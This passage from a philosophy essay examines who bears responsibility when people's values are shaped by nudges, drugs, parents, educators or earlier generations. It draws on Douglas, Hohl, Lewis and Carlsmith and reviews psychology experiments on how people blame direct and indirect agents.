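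A more promising objection is that the spray interferes with people's bodies. Douglas replies that the right to bodily integrity is usually thought to rest on a deeper right to personal autonomy or sovereignty, which is the same right that critics say nudges infringe. Defenders of nudging reply that an influence is acceptable if the public knows that such methods are in use, people can easily avoid it, and it doesn't exploit irrationality. A spray could meet all three conditions. The government could announce that some cafeterias use it, and customers could ask the staff and eat elsewhere. Many people would still think the spray wronged them.

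Douglas leaves defenders of nudging four replies, each with a cost.

| Reply | What it concedes |
|---|---|
| The spray wrongs nobody | A conclusion that many people find hard to believe |
| Some typical nudges do wrong people | The defence fails in the cases it was meant for |
| The spray differs in kind, most plausibly because it acts on the body | Defenders still have to explain why announced, avoidable influence on the body infringes a right when similar influence on motives does not |
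| The spray differs in kind because it obviously seems to | The defence rests on an intuition that nobody has explained |

Even if the third reply succeeds, it can't show that changing people's desires with a drug is worse than changing them by rearranging a shelf. The same objection would apply equally to Douglas's antiviral spray, which has no mental effects.

The second reply seems the best, because step 2 is doubtful. Like Gardner's arms dealer, a landlord who lies to a resident about the hostel can't excuse himself by saying that a neighbour would otherwise have told her the same lie. Replacing an accidental influence is no excuse either. Someone who throws a slate at a passer-by wrongs them, even in a street where the wind often blows slates off roofs.

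Cafeteria Nudge may well be innocent. If it is, that must be because the nudge is mild, easy to ignore and good for most customers. Setting aside its effects on people's bodies, a mild enough spray might have the same features. The planner's redesign does not have them, since it caused a large and lasting change in how residents thought about strangers.

### Do nudges treat people as rational?

Another defence of nudging is that it respects people's capacity to reason. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas tests two versions of this defence, one by the philosopher Andreas Schmidt and one by Neil Levy.

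Schmidt holds that a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably helps people achieve their ends in a given environment. Picking whatever is at eye level can be rational if that is where the healthy food is. This habit works better for a prisoner who wants to live long enough to meet his grandchildren if the prison cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level in its fridges. The nudge makes him more rational by improving the fit between his habits and his surroundings.

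In Douglas's case Thirst Drug, the cafeteria is so cool that the prisoners drink too little. The staff tell the prisoners what they are going to do and why, then spray the air with a thirst-promoting hormone that the body also makes. Thirst normally serves people's ends by keeping them hydrated. The spray makes the prisoners' thirst fit the cool room better, so on Schmidt's account it also makes them more rational.

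Levy claims that nudges usually work by giving people reasons. He argues that putting something in a prominent place amounts to recommending it, and that people respond to the recommendation. Douglas doubts that people recognise it as a recommendation. Someone who took every dropped receipt as advice to visit the shop that issued it would not be recognising a recommendation, even if somebody had once left a receipt for that purpose. In an experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues, only three of 91 people exposed to a food-placement nudge could identify it afterwards. The nudge worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. If people were responding to a recommendation, one might expect disclosure to strengthen the effect.

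Levy could say instead that people learn from a nudge that they have a reason to act, and that they respond more if they do have one. Thirst Drug could work the same way if the hormone had a greater effect on prisoners who were more dehydrated. Their response would then vary with the strength of their reasons to drink, but it would still be doubtful that the staff were treating them as rational. Douglas concludes that opponents of non-consensual brain interventions have to explain what is disrespectful about giving the drug, and that defenders of nudging have to explain why their arguments don't justify giving it, or accept that they do.

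Neither defence extends easily from choices to values. Schmidt measures rationality by people's ends, so his account is little help in judging an influence that changes those ends. Once the residents care less about strangers, avoiding the hostel may suit their new ends. Thirst is also unusual because dehydration both gives people a reason to drink and can make a drug work better. It is hard to imagine a drug that weakened people's concern for strangers only when they had good reason to care less.

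### Does it matter that someone intended the influence?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think deliberate influence can be worse than accidental influence of equal force. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes them as writing that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They think that using subliminal television messages to make people brush their teeth more often might threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than fining people for not wearing a seat belt. A driver who buckles up to avoid the fine has at least made a choice, whereas the messages weaken viewers' control over their own deliberation.

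Douglas quotes the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who supports the distinction with the example of slavery. She says slavery is so wrong partly because somebody else governs the slave, not only because he can't govern himself. But a master has enormous power over his slave as well as intentions for him. A planner whom residents can question and vote out of office has much less power. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt describes a related objection, that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control and so increase the government's unchecked power. Open records and public hearings could partly answer this objection, since it concerns how the planner's power is supervised.

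Intending to change somebody's mind can't be wrong in itself, since the organiser intends this when she hands out an honest leaflet. Hausman and Welch do not object to rational persuasion. They admit that a soft smile or an air of authority may win people over, but they see "a huge difference in aim and attitude" between offering someone facts and exploiting their inattention. In the second case, the influencer tries to replace the other person's judgement with his own.

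By that standard, some environment shaping is close to argument. Suppose another planner moves a bus stop towards the hostel because he hopes that residents will care more about refugees once they meet them. He intends to change their values, but he gives them relevant experience from which they can draw their own conclusions. The planner who reroutes the bus to keep the groups apart also uses the bus deliberately, but he deprives residents of that experience and tries to stop them from finding out what they would think.

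### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen changes

Some philosophers have used intention to explain why acting on the brain is worse than changing someone's surroundings. Birks and Buyx, in *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions* (2018), compare compulsory drug treatment for offenders with a minimally decent prison. Either could weaken an offender's valuable desires along with his criminal ones. But they argue that someone who gives him the drug intends both effects, whereas someone who imprisons him may only foresee the damage to his valuable desires.

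Birks and Buyx use the philosopher William FitzPatrick's distinction between what an act causes and what constitutes it. Explorers who blow up a man blocking the mouth of a cave can't say they meant only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Birks and Buyx apply the same reasoning to a drug that lowers a sex offender's testosterone score from 50 to 20. The drug removes his desire to offend, but a score of 20 also makes him less likely to desire sex with a consenting adult. On their view, this loss is part of what lowering his testosterone amounts to, so whoever intends the treatment intends the loss, whereas prison only causes such a loss.

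Douglas and Zohny, in *The Negative Effects of Neurointerventions*, reply that the drug also only causes the loss of desire. Lowering testosterone is not part of losing a desire in the way that promising to spend your life with someone may be part of getting married. It sets off changes in the brain that weaken the desire over time. The damage done by prison is not always further removed from the act either, since locking someone up deprives him of ordinary sights and sounds almost at once. Douglas and Zohny suspect that people object to brain interventions because they expect them to do more harm, which researchers could check.

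Their reply is convincing, and it means that intention doesn't distinguish giving people drugs from changing their surroundings. The planner who reroutes a bus to keep people apart intends to change their values, whereas the chemist whose sedative unexpectedly dulled people's concern for strangers had no such intention.

Birks and Buyx also give an example in which only the intention varies. A household paints its home green because green is its favourite colour, and the colour happens to make a neighbour less aggressive. It seems implausible that the household has harmed his mental integrity. If it had chosen green to change his desires, we might judge it differently, although Birks and Buyx don't insist on this.

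A planner can likewise have very different responsibilities for the same bus route. Suppose rerouting the bus saves the town £40,000 a year and gradually makes residents care less about strangers.

| What the planner had in mind | Blame for the change in values | Duty to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted residents to care less | Full blame, if the change comes about roughly as he planned | He should abandon the plan and repair the damage, because merely watching it work is not enough |
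| He wanted the money and foresaw the change | Blame if the saving did not justify the change or he ignored a better route, though usually less than if he had wanted it | He should measure the change, look for ways to limit it and reconsider the route if it grows |
| He did not foresee the change but should have | Blame for carelessness | He should start checking and correct what he finds |
| Nobody could have foreseen it | None at first | He should respond once there are signs of it |

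A foreseen side effect is sometimes justified. In one of Kiener and Douglas's cases, a trauma patient, Taylor, has an implant that suppresses painful emotions. It also makes him less able to judge what his choices mean to him, but he accepts this for a while because the implant helps him recover. Taylor agreed to the side effect and benefits from the implant. The planner needs a stronger justification, because the residents did not agree to become more callous and the refugees may be harmed for a saving that mostly benefits other people.

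Ignorance also excuses him only temporarily. Suppose a survey three years later finds that the share of residents who feel they owe help to strangers has fallen from 70% to 55% along the old bus route, but only to 68% elsewhere. That is a good reason to investigate, though other changes on those streets may have caused the difference. If he finds that the route caused it and leaves the route as it is, the effect is no longer unforeseen. He can't keep his excuse by refusing to commission the survey, either. How much he should check depends on how large and how likely the effect is, so moving one park bench wouldn't require a survey.

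### Is influence unavoidable?

The planner may reply that he would have influenced people whatever he did. Sunstein (2024) gives everyday examples of such unavoidable influence. Every shop displays some products more prominently than others, and every menu lists its dishes in some order. Some television channel has to be number 2, and viewers are more likely to choose a channel numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, even though switching takes almost no effort.

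He is right about this, and it would be unfair to blame anyone simply for having some influence. Hausman and Welch agree that shaping must be permissible where it is unavoidable. But the need for some arrangement doesn't excuse the choice of a particular one. Having to put a rubbish dump somewhere doesn't excuse a town for putting it next to the hostel when there is an empty site further out. The planner likewise has to justify his route by comparing it with the others he could have chosen. If every affordable route would have had the same effect on residents' values, there is little to blame him for.

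Sunstein's point also doesn't show that *deliberate* influence is unavoidable. Cafeteria staff could arrange the food to save restocking time, or draw lots for the shelves. But once they know that one arrangement makes customers healthier, drawing lots means accepting a worse result that they could have prevented. Keeping the existing arrangement needs justification too because, as Joel Anderson notes in a review of *Nudge* that Douglas quotes, we can't assume that existing influences are harmless just because they arose in a free market. Someone who knows how the options affect people can avoid trying to change their values, but is responsible for the choice either way.

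The argument is even weaker for things that nobody had to add. The chemist could have left the water alone. Douglas points out that if omissions like this counted as influences of the same kind, because they keep people's values as they were, the Mere Substitution Defence would excuse any intervention. The planner had to decide where the buses would stop, but that would not justify also paying the local radio station to play an alarm before every item about refugees.

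## Who is responsible for values formed in childhood or by earlier generations?

The residents of the imaginary town were adults who already had values when the organiser's leaflets arrived. Suppose she had instead written the reading books for the town's infant school, and a four-year-old learned from them that outsiders are dangerous, then voted twenty years later to close the hostel. At four, the child had no settled standards by which to accept or reject the lesson.

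As with the adult residents, the Voluntary Intervention Principle might relieve the organiser of responsibility for the vote, but not for the distrust behind it. With a four-year-old, she also can't say that the child's judgement played much part, or that she only helped the child see what followed from values the child already had. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay about shaping the values of the future, imagines a parent who wonders whether a small child would, on reflection, despise sharing and charity. He suspects there is no answer, because the child is still "in between a lump of clay and a fully-formed agent".

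Parents can often foresee the result, too. *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation* quotes the finding that large proportions of people keep their parents' religion or political allegiance, even where a good education is available. On Feinberg's test, a predictable response does little to weaken the link to the person who prompted it. Some of the resemblance between parents and children may have causes other than deliberate teaching, but parents who try to pass on their values have little reason to be surprised if they succeed.

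Adults cannot use children's choices as an excuse for the values they instil in them. But adults need an excuse only if they have done something wrong, and a parent who raises a kind child deserves credit for it.

### Could adults leave children's values alone?

Tillson doubts that a policy of having no formative influence makes sense. He can most safely claim not to have influenced people he could never have had contact with, such as Alexander the Great. Children whom nobody raised would be feral at best. But as with the planner's bus routes, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every kind. Adults could still minimize their influence, or accept it only as an unfortunate by-product of what they do for other reasons.

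Tillson thinks that anyone who condemns all formative influence must assume that children, like seeds, have a natural path of growth, and that adults wrong them by blocking it. Even then, adults could help, just as someone can move a seed from a hot road to better soil. He also doubts that each child has a single best path. A block of marble could yield many different statues, although Michelangelo wrote that the sculptor only frees the figure already in it. Natural tendencies aren't always good, either, and Tillson cites Ken Robinson's remark that children have a natural ability to become good pickpockets.

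Tillson also rejects the proposal that teachers should describe rival views without recommending any. A science teacher who presented the ancient theory of the four humours as being as credible as modern medicine would be far too sceptical. He concludes that adults often have good reason to encourage some outcomes and discourage others.

That conclusion is convincing but modest. Even if there are no values a child would naturally develop, she can still object to adults choosing her values and closing off the alternatives. The best-known objection to parental influence takes this form.

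### What may parents teach?

The political philosopher Matthew Clayton bases his objection on children's independence. Hohl (2025) explains in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* that for Clayton, people lack independence if others decide what ends they should pursue. Children can't yet consent to a religion or an ideal of how to live, and may later have reason to object if their parents chose one for them. Clayton compares them to patients in a coma, since a surgeon should wait for a patient to wake up and decide before reshaping her nose.

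Clayton's limit applies mainly to parents' motives. Two children may eat the same meat, one because her parents want her to have a balanced diet and the other because his parents want him to become a committed meat-eater. On his view, only the second child's parents act wrongly. Parents may even choose a religious school for a reason other than making the child religious, such as its being close to home.

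Adam Swift (2020) reaches a similar limit in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* by asking why children should have parents at all. He argues that children need a close relationship with particular adults who have authority over them, and that parents' rights depend on what this relationship requires. It requires parents to be open and spontaneous. An atheist may therefore tell her child what she believes so that they can be close, even if the child becomes an atheist as a result. But she exceeds her authority if she sets out to make him one because she thinks atheism is true. Swift admits that the closeness children need to become autonomous also threatens their autonomy, because they identify with their parents and are likely to absorb their views.

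On both accounts, parents must set aside the fact that they believe their own views to be correct. Hohl rejects this requirement. She points out that a child, unlike a patient in a coma, forms values during the very years in which she can't yet reason fully about them, and takes part in the process by asking questions and arguing. Hohl therefore distinguishes *influencing* a child's values from trying to *control* which values the child ends up with. Parents may try to convince a child of a view because they think it is right, provided that they meet five conditions:

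1. They encourage the child to ask questions and to reflect.
2. They represent different views truthfully.
3. They don't impose sanctions on the child for disagreeing with them about values.
4. They don't instruct the child to show outward allegiance to their values.
5. They respect values that differ from their own.

Parents must meet all five conditions, but doing so is not sufficient. They must also make sure that other adults they don't control significantly influence the child from a young age. Inviting only friends who share the parents' opinions doesn't count. An atheist, for example, must let another adult present the case for Christianity, although she may argue back. She must still step in if anyone teaches her child something harmful. Parents also may not teach views that are objectively harmful to children, or doctrines that require breaking the five conditions.

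In *Enabling children to learn from religions whilst respecting their rights*, Gheaus (2024) takes a similar position on religion. She would allow people to advocate various faiths to children as long as nobody has a monopoly of influence or uses coercion, deceit or manipulation.

Hohl's conditions apply only to matters on which people can reasonably disagree, such as religion or veganism. She finds it plausible that all children must learn certain core views about justice and morality. These presumably include the view that a stranger's suffering matters, so a parent who teaches it doesn't need to present indifference as equally respectable.

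Hohl accepts that her account forbids much that parents now do, including sending children to a religious school to give them a particular faith. Her account is weakest on very young children. She thinks parents can hardly influence a child's views deliberately before the age of two or three, because the child can't understand them. But a father who crosses the road with the pushchair whenever he sees a foreigner may teach his daughter to fear foreigners before she can talk, and encouraging questions does little to protect a child that young.

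A parent who meets all the conditions for permissibly trying to influence a child can still be responsible for the result. If she hopes to convince her son and has good reason to expect that she will, his new values are an intended and foreseen result of her teaching, even though she did nothing wrong. The same is partly true of the parents in Clayton's example who choose the nearest school. If they know that it will probably convert their child, they foresee the conversion without intending it, and they have to justify accepting it.

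### Lewis on teaching and conditioning

Hohl's conditions are meant for parents who try to convince a child. In many older theories of education, adults should instead train a child's feelings before the child can reason. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, defended that tradition in *The Abolition of Man* (1944), citing Aristotle's view that education should make pupils like and dislike what they ought.

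Lewis criticises an English textbook for older schoolchildren. Its authors discuss a tourist who called a waterfall sublime, and tell pupils that he was only describing his own feelings. Lewis expects a boy who reads this to absorb the assumption that judgements of value are unimportant, and ten years later to take one side in a controversy without realising that there is one. Lewis suspects that the authors hardly know what they are doing to the boy. If Lewis is right, they are to blame for carelessness at most, but the boy shares none of that blame, because he thought he was doing his English homework.

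Lewis believes that some feelings are objectively fitting and others are not, and he calls this order the *Tao*, Chinese for "the Way". His main example is a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. The father shares this feeling and thinks it appropriate, so he gives the boy the best he has. Someone who thought the sentiment empty might still instil it because the survivors of a war benefit from other people's willingness to die. Lewis writes of these two kinds of education, "Where the old initiated, the new merely 'conditions'." He compares the older kind of teacher to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the newer kind to a poultry-keeper who makes birds "thus or thus" for purposes the birds know nothing about.

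He then applies the contrast to whole generations:

1. Every new power over nature is also a power of some people over others. Smilde, in *C. S. Lewis*, a summary of the lectures, gives the example of aeroplanes, from which people can drop bombs on one another.
2. Each generation has power over the next, but also rebels against what it inherits and so limits the power of the one before.
3. A generation that perfected eugenics and psychology could make its descendants whatever it pleased. They might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have settled how they used them.
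4. Only a small minority of that generation would hold this power, so a few hundred people would rule over billions. Lewis calls them the conditioners.
5. The conditioners would have to decide what kind of conscience to give everybody else, and so could not let conscience guide the decision. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Only their own impulses would be left to move them.

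Earlier educational reformers had plans of this kind but lacked the means to carry them out. Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. Lewis is grateful that real mothers, nurses and children were obstinate enough to defeat such schemes.

### What would be wrong with the conditioners?

Carlsmith returns to Lewis because he thinks advanced AI could put some people, perhaps in this generation, in a position much like the conditioners'. He takes the danger seriously but finds much of Lewis's argument confused. The conditioners differ from the Roman father in several ways, so it is hard to tell which differences Lewis's objection depends on. We can separate these differences by imagining two more fathers, one who cynically teaches a sentiment he finds useful, and one who loves what he teaches but doesn't believe any values are objective.

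| Who shapes the young | Control over the result | Means | Relation to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman father | Limited | Teaching and example | Shares it and thinks it objectively right |
| Cynical father | Limited | Teaching and example | Thinks it merely useful |
| Loving sceptic | Limited | Teaching and example | Shares it but doesn't think it objectively right |
| Conditioners | Almost complete | Eugenics, propaganda and applied psychology | Recognise no value as binding on them |

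Lewis considers the conditioners' rejection of the *Tao* more important than their power. Carlsmith points out that if so, the objection also applies to ordinary parents who are moral sceptics. However loving they are, they have no objective standard to appeal to, so on Lewis's account they are also poultry-keepers, though with less power. Carlsmith concedes that if there is no moral truth for two people to discover together, it is hard to say how convincing someone to value happiness differs from altering him to suit oneself.

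Carlsmith argues that people who can choose their values can still base that choice on the values they already have, as people do now. If they could make themselves love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse because they love joy and don't want a cruel world. He adds that even if only objective values could make a teacher's authority legitimate, this would not be evidence that objective values exist.

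The cynical father does seem to wrong his son by using him, since he asks the boy to risk his life for a sentiment that he himself thinks worthless. The sceptic who would die for the same city does not do this, whatever his theory of value. Believing in objective values also does not stop someone from becoming a tyrant. Carlsmith says that the existence of true values would not make it acceptable to brainwash everyone into holding them.

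Carlsmith thinks that a creator's control over a person's values need not reduce that person's freedom. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to exist. Whichever person is created will receive a machine that can produce either paperclips or joy. Whoever diverts the boulder knows that Bob will choose joy, but Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anyone else, since nobody threatens him or interferes with his reasoning as he decides. If this is right, Diana, who designed Ernie from a single cell, could be fully responsible for an act that was also Ernie's free choice.

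Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain while she sleeps. Carlsmith thinks Lewis overlooks this distinction, which matters because influence over distant generations mostly affects which people will exist. The distinction is less helpful for education, because a girl who learns to read from the organiser's books would have existed whichever books the school bought. Carlsmith treats raising children as changing someone who is already there. He also admits that creating contented people isn't always innocent, since a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would still seem to be a tyrant.

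Greater control does affect blame in another way, because the conditioners would know exactly what they were producing and couldn't plead ignorance, as a campaigner sometimes can.

Carlsmith puts more weight on the means. He asks whether people consent to an influence, understand what it involves and are free to leave. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He allows an exception when a Nazi is about to kill five children. A bystander may then shoot the Nazi with a dart that makes him permanently kind. Tillson similarly suggests that British agents would have been justified in slipping leading Nazis a pill that changed their beliefs, if this would have averted the Holocaust. Both exceptions involve adults who threaten terrible harm, so they don't justify doing the same to an infant.

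Small children can't consent to their upbringing, understand where it leads or opt out of it, so only limits on how their values are formed can protect them. Hohl's conditions are one attempt to specify which methods are acceptable. By that standard, the conditioners would wrong their descendants even if they sincerely believed in everything they taught, because they would leave nobody able to disagree.

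### When the people who shaped the values are dead

We can blame dead authors for a harmful reading book, but they can't rewrite it or pay for the damage it did. In *Children, Religion and Influence in Philosophy of Education*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Tillson says that whoever is best placed to keep a person's wellbeing from falling below an adequate level has a duty to do so. If they fail, the duty passes to whoever is next best placed. Tillson is concerned with the child's welfare, but a similar rule seems reasonable for harm the child may later do to others. Teachers who inherit the organiser's books aren't to blame for writing them, but they now have a duty to check and replace them. If they learn what harm the books do and keep using them, they are also to blame.

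A generation can't escape its duty to its successors by refusing to shape their values. Carlsmith observes that this leaves those values to chance and to whoever is still trying to influence them. He thinks stepping back can be wise, but he sees no reason to prefer it in principle.

### Does it help if the children later approve?

A thorough enough upbringing produces gratitude along with the values it teaches. Parents often defend a strict upbringing by saying that their children will thank them one day, but those thanks can't justify it on their own. Suppose one school teaches 100 pupils to care about strangers and another teaches 100 to distrust them. Twenty years later, 90 former pupils of each school say that they are glad of what they learned. If their approval justified the teaching, it would justify both schools equally.

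If later approval justified how a person's values were formed, the most effective indoctrination would also be the easiest to justify. Tillson's *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights* discusses the philosopher of education Paul Hirst, who grew up in a fundamentalist Christian sect and concluded late in life that his parents had wronged him by indoctrinating him and stifling his emotional development. If later approval were enough, his parents would not have wronged him had they indoctrinated him so thoroughly that he never objected.

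Hirst's complaint isn't circular in the same way, since his upbringing was meant to keep him from making it. The complaint isn't conclusive, because later influences may also have shaped his judgement, and some people reject a good upbringing for poor reasons. But such a complaint is usually better evidence about an upbringing than gratitude is.

Gratitude for an upbringing counts for more when the person could have come to disapprove of it. Suppose a third school also teaches concern for strangers, but introduces its pupils to people who disagree and never punishes dissent. If only 70 of its 100 pupils later approve, their approval is better evidence than that of the 90 from either of the other schools, because they had a real opportunity to conclude otherwise. It is still not conclusive, because their teachers chose which dissenters they met and taught them how to weigh an argument.

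Adults can sometimes avoid the circularity by judging a change in advance. Carlsmith suggests that it may be enough if he expects to endorse the result from his present point of view. A resident who asks a friend to make her more patient can judge the change this way because she already wanted patience. A newborn has no earlier point of view, so the adults who raise her have to justify what they teach by other reasons, such as what is good for her and what she will owe to other people. They remain responsible if those reasons turn out to be bad.

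Later approval does affect the responsibility of the person who gives it. Suppose that at 40 the Roman father's son hears the case against dying for one's country, thinks it over and keeps his father's view. His father is no less responsible for teaching it to him. But if the son then teaches it to his own child, he can't plead that he is only passing on what he was too young to question.

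## Why do people blame indirect agents less?

Many people would blame the organiser in the imaginary town less than they would blame an official who locked the hostel himself. Reactions like this give the Voluntary Intervention Principle much of its appeal. Philosophers also rely on people's reactions when they ask whether the drugged residents are to blame.

People may blame the residents less because somebody influenced them, or blame the organiser less because she acted through the residents. These two reactions are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Psychologists have tested both.

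### Blame for the person influenced

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 adults in the United States about a government that left its people short of food. Hungry industrial workers then raided a village, stole food and killed people. In one version, the government had destroyed farm machinery and burned food stores to provoke the raid. In the other, it had done so by accident. The workers faced the same shortage in both versions and knew nothing of any plot. Yet average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was a plot. For the government, the average was 5.05 when it was an accident and 6.27 when it was a plot.

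In a second study with 334 participants, the government always plotted an attack on a particular village, but in one version the workers attacked a different one. Average blame for the workers was 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked another. Blame for the government was almost the same in both versions (6.05 and 6.01). So participants did not simply move blame from the workers to the government, as they would have if they were dividing a fixed amount.

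Phillips and Shaw think participants blamed the workers less because they saw the government as controlling the workers from a distance. In further studies with four stories, ratings of how far the plotter *made* the other person act helped explain the reduction in blame, but ratings of how wrongly the plotter had behaved did not. These judgements are correlated, which does not show that one produces the other. Another 300 participants read the same stories, and those who rated the pressure of the situation found it about equally strong whether or not there was a plot.

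It is hard to see why the workers should deserve less blame because of a plot they knew nothing about, when their reasons and temptations were the same. Pereboom's cases are meant to show that any cause beyond a person's control can excuse that person, so he would not expect the government's motive to matter either.

A plot can involve wanting to provoke someone, wanting a particular result and bypassing the person's judgement. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) separated these factors in seven experiments with 480 participants each. In one of their six stories, a tourist on a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man. Each participant read one version of one story and rated each character's moral responsibility, blame,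 free will and causal role. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

It made no significant difference to the businessman's score whether the tourist was a person or a pigeon, whether he dropped the object deliberately, or whether he merely foresaw the businessman's reaction. His intentions and his method did matter. These are the average scores when the person influenced meant to kill:

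| What the influencer intended | Influencer | Person influenced |
|---|---|---|
| To provoke the other person, without foreseeing a death | 4.95 | 5.47 |
| To provoke the other person, foreseeing a death but not intending it | 5.13 | 5.44 |
| To cause the death by changing the surroundings (sixth experiment) | 6.11 | 4.87 |
| To cause the death by changing the surroundings (seventh experiment) | 5.90 | 5.42 |
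| To cause the death by bypassing the person's reasoning | 6.50 | 3.63 |

In the version with changed surroundings, the tourist drops a nut because he knows that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded by the splash. In the bypassing version, the tourist drops a pill that makes the businessman desperately want to kill. The businessman's average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the pill version, so participants on average still held him responsible when the tourist used the nut.

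The effect of the tourist's wish for Cedric's death is less certain. In the sixth experiment, the wish seemed to lower the businessman's score from 5.44 to 4.87, but a new group gave him 5.42 under the same conditions. Bypassing his reasoning lowered the score by 1.79 points, which is much harder to explain by differences between groups.

### Blame for the influencer

Hart and Honoré thought that people pick out free and deliberate acts as causes. Suppose someone throws a lighted cigarette into a shrub. If the wind fans the flames, we tend to blame whoever threw the cigarette, but if a second person pours petrol on them, we tend to say that person caused the fire to spread. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) reports that experiments by McClure, Hilton and Sutton support this view, since participants preferred voluntary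 acts to physical events as explanations.

But the person with the cigarette did nothing to make anyone fetch petrol. Similarly, in an experiment by Lagnado and Channon, a wife deliberately gives her sick husband an overdose and the ambulance centre deliberately ignores her call, but she does nothing to make it ignore her. Participants blamed whoever acted last slightly more. These results don't show how people judge someone who sets out to make another person act.

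Murray and Lombrozo come closer, because they varied whether the businessman meant to kill Cedric or only foresaw his death. When the tourist foresaw the death without wanting it, his responsibility score was 5.74 if the businessman didn't intend it either and 5.13 if he did. When the tourist had planned the death, the scores were 6.30 and 6.11. Participants therefore held the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill, but only slightly less if the tourist wanted the same result. The organiser wanted the hostel closed, so this finding gives little reason to expect people to hold her less responsible.

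The seventh experiment resembles the comparison between the planner and the chemist. Both tourists intended the death and knew what the businessman would do. The one who used the drug scored 6.50, and the one who used the nut scored 5.90, which is still high for somebody who only spilled coffee. Participants may have added blame for the drugging itself, even though the questions were about Cedric's death.

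Cheung and colleagues described a case in which Adam hires Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. In one study, 90 British participants could give each man any blame rating from 0 to 100. They blamed both heavily, giving Ben 91.0 and Adam 83.4. A later study with 136 participants varied what each man intended. When Adam had asked Ben only to "rough up" Veronica, Adam received 85.2 and Ben 94.0. When Adam had ordered the killing, the ratings were 91.9 and 92.3, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ben's intention did not change how participants compared the two men.

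The reduction therefore disappeared once the instigator intended the death. But this doesn't refute the Voluntary Intervention Principle, which excludes cases where people act in concert, as Adam and Ben did. Ratings this close to 100 also make any difference hard to detect.

People sometimes blame the more distant agent more. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues described an oil spill to 144 participants. Participants gave the company that made the decisions about installing the rig 78.81 out of 100 for blame, and the company that installed it 60.80. However, the deciding company had also failed to trigger the rig's fail-safe, so participants may have been blaming it for something it did directly.

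In another of their experiments, a chairman approves a programme to raise profits and a vice president carries it out. When the programme harmed the environment, 164 participants held the chairman more responsible than the vice president, with ratings of 73.16 and 63.87. When it helped the environment, the chairman's rating was only 29.02 and the vice president's was 54.12. People do credit reformers such as Frederick Douglass, which seems to conflict with this result, but Douglass was trying to end slavery, whereas the benefit to the environment was a side effect of seeking profit.

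### What happens when people compare the two agents

The best-known evidence that people are too lenient towards indirect agents comes from *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009). Participants read about a company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In the direct version, the company raised the price to $9. In the indirect version, it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Participants who read only one version rated the first company's behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher meant less ethical. The average was 6.85 for the direct version and 5.05 for the indirect one, even though patients paid more in the indirect version.

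Other participants saw both versions together and rated which was worse on a scale from −5 (direct) to 5 (indirect). Their average was 0.94, so they considered the sale slightly worse. The same reversal occurred among 165 people in and around Harvard, who read about a developer that either cleaned up 40% of the toxic waste on a site or sold the land to a firm that cleaned up none.

If people drop a distinction as soon as they see both cases, that is some evidence that they never held it as a principle. They may have overlooked the patients when they read about what looked like an ordinary sale.

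But the reversal is hard to interpret, because the indirect company's decision also led to greater harm. The price rose by $12 in the indirect version and by $6 in the direct one. Someone who gave indirect harm only 60% of its full weight would treat the $12 rise as equivalent to $7.20, and would still consider the sale worse. Participants may therefore have reversed their verdict while still discounting indirect harm.

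Royzman and Baron (2002) asked people to compare two ways of causing the same harm, one direct and one indirect, and participants tended to judge the direct way worse. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated part of this work in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 online participants in the United States. In one scenario, an official who wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver can either lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20.

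The preference for indirect harm reappeared in both groups, at just under half a standard deviation, compared with 0.70 in the original study. The students showed it even though they were taking a course that covered biases in judgement. Still, the published averages for the American group imply that roughly 55% considered the two ways of denying the man a liver equally wrong, while 30% considered lowering his score worse and 15% considered raising the others' scores worse.

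So the preference sometimes remains even when people compare direct and indirect harm. In these scenarios, however, the official changes the list himself either way, and the harm to the patient doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. The scenarios show that some people care about the physical route to a harm, but not that people would excuse the organiser because her neighbours voted.

### Is the lower blame a mistake?

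Paharia and colleagues conclude from a later experiment that, unless prompted, people do not think about the possibly dubious motives of those who cause harm indirectly. A reader may not ask why a small company would pay $12 million for a barely profitable drug, or whether the seller guessed the reason. If this explanation is right, people blame the organiser less because they think about the vote and not about why she campaigned. That would be a mistake, which influencers can exploit.

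Acting through someone else may also make people more willing to do harm. In a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants were more willing to have someone given electric shocks when another person administered them.

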